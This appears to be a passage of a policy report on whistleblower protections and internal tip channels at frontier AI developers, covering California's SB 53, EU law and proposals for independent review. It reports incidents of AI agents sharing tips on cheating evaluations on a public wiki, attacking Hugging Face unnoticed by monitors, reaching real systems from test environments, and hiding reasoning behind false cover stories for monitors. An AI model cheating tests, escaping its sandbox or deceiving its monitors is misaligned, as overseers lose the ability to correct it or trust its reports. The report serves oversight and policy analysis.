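A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The harm need not have happened yet, but a danger that could at worst injure 40 people is outside the definition, however likely it is.

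The second ground has no such threshold. If the engineer's company promised a cyberattack test in its published framework and skipped it, she would not have to show that anyone could have died. This ground will usually be easier to use, because a skipped test is easier to document than the risk of a future disaster.

The anonymous process requires only a good-faith belief that one of the two grounds applies. The developer must update the reporter monthly on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. An anonymous reporter sees these updates only if she logs back in, which most never do.

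At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The rule stops managers from burying a concern indefinitely, and it applies even if a company's own policy leaves escalation to its staff's judgement. But it also means that within three months every senior executive could see the details of a folder that only six people can open, so the developer should remove from the quarterly summary anything that directors don't need in order to understand the danger.

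AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy refers staff to SB 53 but does not promise monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do both in practice, and SB 53 requires both regardless of what the policy says, but employees who know only the policy will not know what to ask for.

SB 53 also bars developers from making rules or contracts that prevent covered employees from raising these matters with the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work at all times or by sending one every year.

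An employee who has suffered retaliation can sue. She must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in how the developer treated her. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate reasons even without her report. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay her legal fees if she wins.

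Shifting the burden this way helps because a manager's motive is hard to prove. The employee would still have to show that the company knew or suspected she was the reporter, so someone who reported anonymously would generally have to give up her anonymity to sue.

From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, anonymised and aggregated. The summary will include only reports made to the state, so it will not show how well companies' internal channels work. But if it lists many reports from staff who had first tried their employer's channel, that would be a strong sign of trouble.

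### Illinois, New York and Congress

Illinois copied California's approach in SB 315, which, according to FLI, bans retaliation on the same two grounds and requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. The law takes effect in January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the same time, requires safety frameworks and incident reports but has no equivalent rules for staff. Employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is wider than SB 53 in some ways. It protects former employees and some contractors as well as current staff, and it covers conduct that they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of victims. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, and the law doesn't require employers to run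 an anonymous channel.

No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would ban retaliation against employees and contractors who report AI-related breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker could take a complaint to the Department of Labor and later to court, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would not require an internal channel. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass and expand the pending proposals.

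The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. In late September 2026 OpenAI's president signed its *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, and President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to Koch. One of the accord's four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Staff would then have someone knowledgeable outside the company to talk to, but they could not enforce a moral commitment in court if their employer objected to the conversation.

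### European Union law

The EU's AI Act regulates AI products and general-purpose models. From 2 August 2026, it extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Before that date, they had protection only if the breach also fell under a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

The EU Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, and it protects far more people than SB 53. OpenAI's EU appendix lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, volunteers and people who help a reporter, among others. Workers can go straight to a public authority without first telling their employer. If an employer takes action against a worker after a report, it must prove that it did so for another reason.

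They can also go to the press if they have already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time. Otherwise, they can do so only if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or that someone might destroy the evidence.

The directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, so on this point California requires more of developers than the EU does. The directive covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, but it would not cover a dangerous decision that the AI Act permits. Its protections come through the national laws of member states, so an engineer in San Francisco would have a harder time relying on them than one who works in Europe.

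Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI have another reason to tell staff about their channels. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include reminding staff of the whistleblower policy every year and publishing it on the company's website.

### Disputes over who and what the laws cover

The most common complaint about SB 53 is that it protects too few people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law's definition of who is protected leaves room for argument. An engineer who runs cyberattack tests is plainly responsible for assessing risk, but one who maintains the storage system and notices an empty folder may not be, even though she has seen the same evidence. The definition excludes contractors.

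California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities or to a superior, so the storage engineer could report a breach of SB 53 itself and be protected. The general law does not protect reports of dangers that break no law, a situation that OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees complained about in a 2024 open letter. In that situation, only covered employees are protected, and only when the danger is catastrophic.

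The narrow definition probably matters less for the anonymous channel than for lawsuits. A company that receives an unsigned report can't tell whether the sender is a covered employee without asking about her job, which would undermine her anonymity. The simplest course is to accept reports from everyone. OpenAI does not restrict who may use its anonymous line for these concerns. AIWI takes this as a sign that the company has adopted the broad reading, and recommends that other developers do the same.

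Company promises that go beyond the statute offer weaker protection than the statute itself. Most US technology workers are employed "at will", so either side can end the job at any time for almost any lawful reason. AIWI points out that standard contract terms preserve this discretion, so a policy against retaliation may not give a dismissed employee an enforceable right. A contractor relying on OpenAI's policy therefore has only the company's promise, while SB 53 also protects covered employees.

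A different objection is that the catastrophic threshold leaves out most of the harm an AI model is likely to do. Suppose researchers find that a chatbot encourages suicidal users to kill themselves, and executives release it anyway. Each death is a separate incident, so the total could pass 50 without the risk counting as catastrophic. SB 53's defenders could reply that it was written for rare disasters that existing law handled badly, and that consumer-protection and product-liability law cover cases like the chatbot's. Those laws may let a victim's family sue the company, but they may not protect the researcher who warned it unless she can point to a law that the release broke.

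The Information reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on the grounds that the laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, publicly endorse SB 53 in September 2025. The concern about trade secrets is strongest when staff go to the press, and much weaker when they report to a state official or use an internal channel, where the secret stays in the company.

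OpenAI's position is close to this distinction. In announcing its new policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. It is hard for an employee to know in advance which disclosures are protected. In May 2026 the company also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it says explains how its practices fit the California and EU rules. Staff can check what the company does against this public document.

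### Routes outside the company

An employee who doesn't trust her employer's channel can report elsewhere, and several outside routes offer stronger legal protection. California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline that takes reports about SB 53. OpenAI's policy lists this hotline and states that staff need not notify the company before contacting any government body, including Congress.

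People can report a developer to the SEC if it has misled investors, perhaps by overstating how carefully it tests its models. The SEC accepts anonymous tips if the sender has a lawyer, and in larger cases it pays rewards of 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects. In *Digital Realty* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, cover only people who have reported to the SEC. Those rules do not protect someone who reports securities fraud only to her employer, though the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may still do so.

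The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and has specialist staff, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous while receiving updates and answering questions. No US agency offers a comparable tool for AI safety. The tool takes reports of possible breaches of the AI Act, so an engineer at an American developer could use it if the model in question is on the European market. It is much less certain that European law would protect her job in California.

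Someone who isn't sure she has found a real problem can get advice first. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts, whom they help choose, without revealing confidential information. AIWI also refers people to lawyers who work for free, and advises anyone with a serious concern to see a lawyer before reporting internally. The National Whistleblower Center goes further and advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers.

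That advice protects the reporter, but it can delay the correction of a dangerous mistake. The company's staff can take a model out of use the same afternoon, while an outside agency would first have to understand the report and then persuade or compel the company to act. If the engineer thinks her colleagues forgot the test, telling the company is the quickest remedy. If she thinks the leadership chose to skip it, she has more reason to go to the Attorney General first, or at the same time.

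Employees have less certain protection when they report to independent safety organisations. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but does not mention outside evaluators such as METR. FLI gave Anthropic and Google full marks for protecting staff who report AI risks to external safety bodies, and gave OpenAI no points. Two of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say the company objected to their dealings with such organisations. Employees whose jobs include talking to evaluators would benefit from having the limits of that permission in writing.

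## Which dangerous AI practices a tip channel can catch

Even with a safe channel and an honest investigator, an engineer's report may fail because of its subject. Theft of stock is easy to investigate because somebody sees it, the stockroom records show a shortfall, a rule forbids it, and the investigators have no reason to protect the thief. Few dangers at an AI developer have all of these features.

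The table covers five kinds of practice. Breaches of the safety framework include both skipped tests and missing safeguards.

| Practice | Who is likely to know | Records that could prove it | Reviewer without a conflict of interest | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the safety framework | Testers and engineers near the release process | Test logs, checklists, launch approvals | Internal audit or an outside evaluator | Whoever can withdraw the model |
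| Hidden or late-reported incident | Staff who cleaned up, and people they told | Network logs, messages | Someone outside the security, legal and press teams | The board or a regulator |
| Misleading statement | People who have seen both the statement and the facts | The statement, its drafts, the test results | An outside evaluator who sees unredacted documents | The board or a regulator |
| Lawful decision staff think reckless | Often dozens of people | Launch approvals, written objections | Someone whose pay does not depend on the launch | The chief executive or the board |
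| Hazard nobody has recognised | Nobody, or several people who each know a part | Logs that nobody has read | Almost anyone, until the question is who missed it | The team running the system |

An investigator can usually check a tip about a breach, a hidden incident or a misleading statement as they would a tip about fraud, by comparing what happened with a rule or a claim. Reckless but lawful decisions and unrecognised hazards are generally harder to confirm, because the decisions break no rule and the hazards have no witness. There are exceptions among all five kinds.

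### Breaches of the safety framework

In a 2024 review quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies, Anthropic admitted three lapses in following its own framework. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, the evaluations were not explicitly designed to establish a safety margin mentioned in the framework's previous version.

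An investigator can confirm that an evaluation was late by checking dates, but has to know how to test models to confirm that it left out a testing technique. Even experts could disagree about whether a test's design establishes a safety margin. A compliance officer who usually handles expense claims could probably confirm only the lateness, which is the least likely of these lapses to hurt anyone. A report of a three-day delay may therefore lead to a finding, while a report that a test was far too easy does not.

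The people best able to judge a test are often the ones who designed it. At a developer with one small evaluation team, everyone qualified to review a complaint about a test may have a stake in the outcome.

### Hidden or late-reported incidents

For about two months in 2026, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers, to swap tips on cheating in the tasks the company was testing them on. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). The agents made more than 15,000 edits to the public site, so the incident itself was easy to prove.

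It is much harder to say whether OpenAI reported it late, because that depends on a deadline. According to Nolan, no US law required the company to disclose such an incident. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most severe, but according to The Next Web, the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI signed do not cover this kind of event. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. An internal investigator could therefore have confirmed every claim in a tip about the wiki and still had no grounds for calling OpenAI's silence a breach.

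An allegation of pressure is even harder to confirm. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not directly address the allegation about executives. Unless someone put the instruction in writing, an investigator would have to choose between two accounts of a conversation.

A developer could make most reports of late disclosure checkable by setting its own disclosure deadline. If its rules gave managers three days to tell the board about any escape from a test environment, an investigator would only have to compare two dates. OpenAI said in September that it would publish a framework for disclosing such incidents.

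### Misleading statements

To report a misleading statement, someone has to know both what the company said and what happened. An engineer may know that the results folder for a safety test is empty, but never see the slide telling directors that every test has run. The person who wrote the slide may have relied in good faith on a checklist that marked every test as done. A developer could make such errors easier to catch by letting the people who ran the tests read its safety summaries before the board receives them.

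Investigators can rarely prove that a claim of low risk is false, because it is an assessment rather than a factual claim, such as a claim that a test ran. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The evaluator METR read the report and non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim. That is a serious criticism, but it is not a finding that Anthropic misled anyone or that the risk was high.

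Omissions are also difficult to catch. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of similar cases. One of them says the company refused to answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, adds that OpenAI left the wiki out of what METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research could investigate. Because OpenAI's network addresses visited the wiki just before the edits stopped, he infers that the company knew about it before the Hugging Face break-in. The visits suggest that someone at OpenAI had noticed, but they don't show what the people who set the terms of the investigation knew. Unlike an outsider, an internal investigator could find out by reading those people's messages.

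If executives made the statement, a finding may have consequences for the investigators' own bosses. Breaching SB 53 also creates legal liability for the company, so its lawyers have a reason to keep any finding vague.

### Lawful decisions that staff think reckless

These decisions usually leave written records and have many witnesses, such as the people who spoke to Mills about unreleased models. An investigator could read the launch approval and the objections to it in an afternoon, so the facts are often easier to establish than in a fraud case.

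The decision is hard to judge. According to Mills, some insiders believe that researchers can work out how to control the most advanced models, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. If the experts inside a company disagree this much, being wrong is not in itself misconduct.

But a developer can set rules for how it makes decisions. It could require whoever approves a launch to read the test results first and answer each written objection. A tip that the approver never saw the cyberattack test results would then be as easy to check as a tip about a missing signature. OpenAI's review of safety concerns already covers this sort of question, but not whether the decision was safe.

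Anonymity adds less in disputes over whether a model is ready, because managers often know who objects. It could be more useful for finding out how many people object. If 60 per cent of a safety team say in an anonymous poll that a model is not ready, directors learn how widely the concern is shared, which they could not learn from one memo.

### Hazards nobody has recognised

A tip channel can't catch a problem that nobody has noticed. When Anthropic's models hacked other companies during testing, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access.

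The records of what the models did contained the evidence all along. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of those records traced all four cases to tests built by the same partner. A person reading one transcript a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 4,000 years to finish them all. Unrecognised hazards can therefore be easy to confirm once someone looks, but only software can search that many transcripts.

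Since the incidents, Anthropic has built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent tests and found several faulty set-ups that models had exploited without compromising anything outside. These were near misses of the kind that pilots report to NASA.

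Monitoring software works best when the model does not hide or misrepresent what it is doing. Anthropic said that Claude had never tried to conceal its actions in these incidents. Mills's sources, however, describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them, and OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face. In such cases, people may notice problems that the software misses.

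Sometimes the knowledge is also split between people. An engineer at Anthropic's testing partner may have known that the environment was online, while someone at Anthropic knew that the models had been told otherwise. Neither would have seen a danger, but if both had felt free to mention something odd, someone reading the two notes together could have spotted it. That would require a channel that accepts unexplained observations as well as accusations, and that is open to contractors and testing partners.

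### How the known cases came to light

Six well-documented cases give some idea of how dangers at AI developers become public. They are not a representative sample.

| Case | What insiders had done beforehand | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 2026 | Two employees had warned executives about monitoring | The victim announced the breach |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, 2026 | Some staff had known for weeks | Two outside researchers found the edits |
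| Weak security at OpenAI, from before late 2022 | Staff had complained to leaders and the board | Sources talked to the press |
| Anthropic models reach real systems, 2026 | Nobody is known to have noticed | Anthropic checked its records and announced it |
| Weak argument in an Anthropic risk report, 2026 | Unknown | METR reviewed the report |
| Unreleased models that staff think unsafe, 2026 | Staff had argued about them internally | A researcher resigned publicly, and others talked to the press |

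No internal tip channel is known to have played a part in any of these cases. In several, though, the company's leaders already had the warning a channel would have delivered.

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no new protections followed. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard carried its account in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees had already given their names, so anonymity would not have made the warning more likely. A tip channel could have helped only by taking the warning to someone who was not responsible for the schedule.

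Telling the board did not necessarily help either. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes years of internal complaints about security, based on accounts from five people familiar with the matter. Staff took these complaints to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and invests heavily in security. In August a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of the sources.

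The story appeared after federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. That charge doesn't prove the complaints right, since they were mostly about code and documents. But prosecutors also say he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, which is closer to what staff had feared.

Two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher, found the wiki while searching the open web for unauthorised agent activity in late August. Nobody had tipped them off, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). They could find it only because the agents had used a public site. If the agents had met on one of OpenAI's own servers, as the Hugging Face agents did, insiders would have been the only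 possible source.

Koch writes that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done only after the victim had announced the breach. Victims are a reliable source of reports, but they report only after the harm has happened.

A qualified outsider with access can review a company's risk reports. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its risk report in response to METR's review. For an earlier risk report, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts (*METR's Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). However, the company chooses what to hand over, and an evaluator can't ask for files about an incident it doesn't know about.

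Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing each other and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). A month later he was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing at the speaker's request (*The Straits Times' Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). His warning was about the direction of the whole industry, so no compliance officer could have closed it as substantiated.

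These cases are biased toward the view that AI developers' main problem is failing to act on warnings. Warnings that leaders accept seldom reach a newspaper, because someone whose report worked has no reason to call a reporter. Transformer reports that almost all the whistleblowers its journalist has dealt with first raised the matter informally, usually more than once, and then tried an official channel without success.

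### Why the lack of known successes proves little

Suppose a tip channel has helped a developer to fix n dangers, and that each success has a chance r of becoming public. If they become public independently, the chance that outsiders have heard of none is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a channel has caught ten dangers and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of becoming public, outsiders will have heard of none about 60 per cent of the time. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the channel has caught ten dangers or none. After hearing of none, she should still put the chance of ten at about 37 per cent (0.6 ÷ 1.6). If the company published every outcome, hearing of none would rule out ten.

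The actual value of r is probably low. The reporter wants to stay hidden, the company has little desire to publicize a near miss, and if a model is withdrawn in time, there is no victim to complain. Even when a company publishes its mistakes, it may not say how it found them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including one in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. A tip, a monitor or an engineer's question in a meeting could have revealed such a lapse.

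The argument does not show that the channels work, because outsiders would hear equally little about a channel that nobody uses. None of the leading developers publishes figures, so the channels could be working or unused.

### Reviewers with access and no stake in the decision

A reviewer must be able to tell whether a test was weak, have permission to read the logs, and have no role in the launch. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes that internal auditors, who are independent of management, act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers, take cases to the board and advise reporters on protecting themselves. The paper notes that this is not a typical job for auditors. Most would need a technical expert's help to assess a tip about a missing cyberattack test.

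An outside evaluator could supply the expertise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from management and helps choose the company's directors. Since April 2026, it has been able to request external review of risk reports. It must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic. If the Trust could also request external review of individual tips, someone other than the accused executives could decide when a case needs an outsider.

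Developers will object that this gives more people access to their secrets. The charges against the OpenAI engineer are a reminder that a trusted insider can be a spy, and a rival could use a file of staff complaints to find weaknesses in a company's defences. A reviewer doesn't need a copy of the code or the model, though. She can read the relevant logs on the company's own machines and take away only her finding. Her access can be limited to one case and expire when it closes, and the company can record everything she opens.

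It may also be hard to find a suitable reviewer, because most people with the right skills work for a developer, hold its shares or hope for a contract. Letting the reporter object to a reviewer before the case starts would be a modest improvement, and she can do this through a two-way anonymous inbox.

### A route to the board that requires an answer

OpenAI staff took their security complaints to both executives and directors, so a channel to the board needs to oblige directors to respond. Directors could be required to record each serious safety report in their minutes and answer the reporter in writing within, say, 30 days. If they judged the risk acceptable, the reporter would still be disappointed, but the directors would be on record as having made the decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions a designated government body as another possible recipient,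 which would matter most when the directors themselves support taking the risk.

The most likely objection to a tip channel is that reports would overload it, but a frontier developer can easily afford the staff to handle them. If each of the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier petition sent one safety report a year, screening them at two hours each would take 788 hours. If one in ten then needed a 40-hour investigation, the 39 investigations would take another 1,560 hours. The total is a little more than one person's full-time work for a year.

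Directors have limited time, so they should not see every report. They could immediately receive any report that accuses a senior executive or concerns a model already in use, and a quarterly summary of the rest. A reviewer who answers to the chief executive might be too lenient when sorting the reports, so an outside reviewer could check a random sample of those that never reached the board.

AI tools could make long, plausible reports so easy to write that a tip channel receives more than its staff can read. The company could handle the volume by using software to group similar reports, as long as a person reads at least one from every group.

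### Evidence that survives the report

The proof of the wiki incident survived on a public website that OpenAI did not control. Anthropic could trace its test failures because it had kept the transcripts. But the engineer's evidence is a log that her manager may be able to delete.

The simplest protection is to lock the relevant records as soon as a report arrives. If the report is about a missing test, these would be the test logs, the release checklist with its editing history, the launch approval and the messages of whoever signed the approval. The lock should prevent deletion while keeping the records in place, without copying them, because a second copy could also be stolen.

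Suddenly locking a model's records can reveal who reported a problem, as can requesting the logs of just one model. Keeping every model's release records for a fixed period, perhaps two years, would avoid this and help with reports that arrive late.

Lawyers may object that old records can be used against the company in court, and staff may not want their employer to keep their messages for years. Limiting the rule to launch decisions and test results would address much of the privacy objection. The legal objection is harder to address because the records that could embarrass a company in court are often the ones an investigator needs. If a developer deletes them early, some true reports will be impossible to confirm.

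### Test reports

Soltes contacted a sample of corporate hotlines and found faults in a fifth of them. A developer could have an outside firm test its channel the same way, and also plant harmless discrepancies for investigators to find. For example, the firm might arrange for a dummy model's results folder to be empty, report this anonymously, and see who reads the report, how long a reply takes and whether the investigators reach the right answer. It could also ask a few managers to guess who sent the report.

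Such tests would estimate some of the probabilities in the formula for a channel's success, but a handful of them establishes little. A channel that fails with probability f will pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Ten passes are still reasonably consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent, since a channel with that rate would pass all ten about 5 per cent of the time. After 30 passes, the equivalent failure rate is just under 10 per cent.

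Test reports take up investigators' time, and an investigator who suspects a test may take a real report less seriously. If investigators are told that tests happen, but never when, they have a reason to handle every report properly, because any of them could be a graded test. The planted problem should be a fault in the records, never an accusation against a real person.

The tests don't cover the step where the OpenAI warnings seem to have failed, because nobody will withdraw a valuable model over a fake report. Directors could rehearse that step separately by ordering the team behind a model that staff use every day to take it offline for an hour. The team would lose an hour's work, and the directors would find out whether anyone follows the order.
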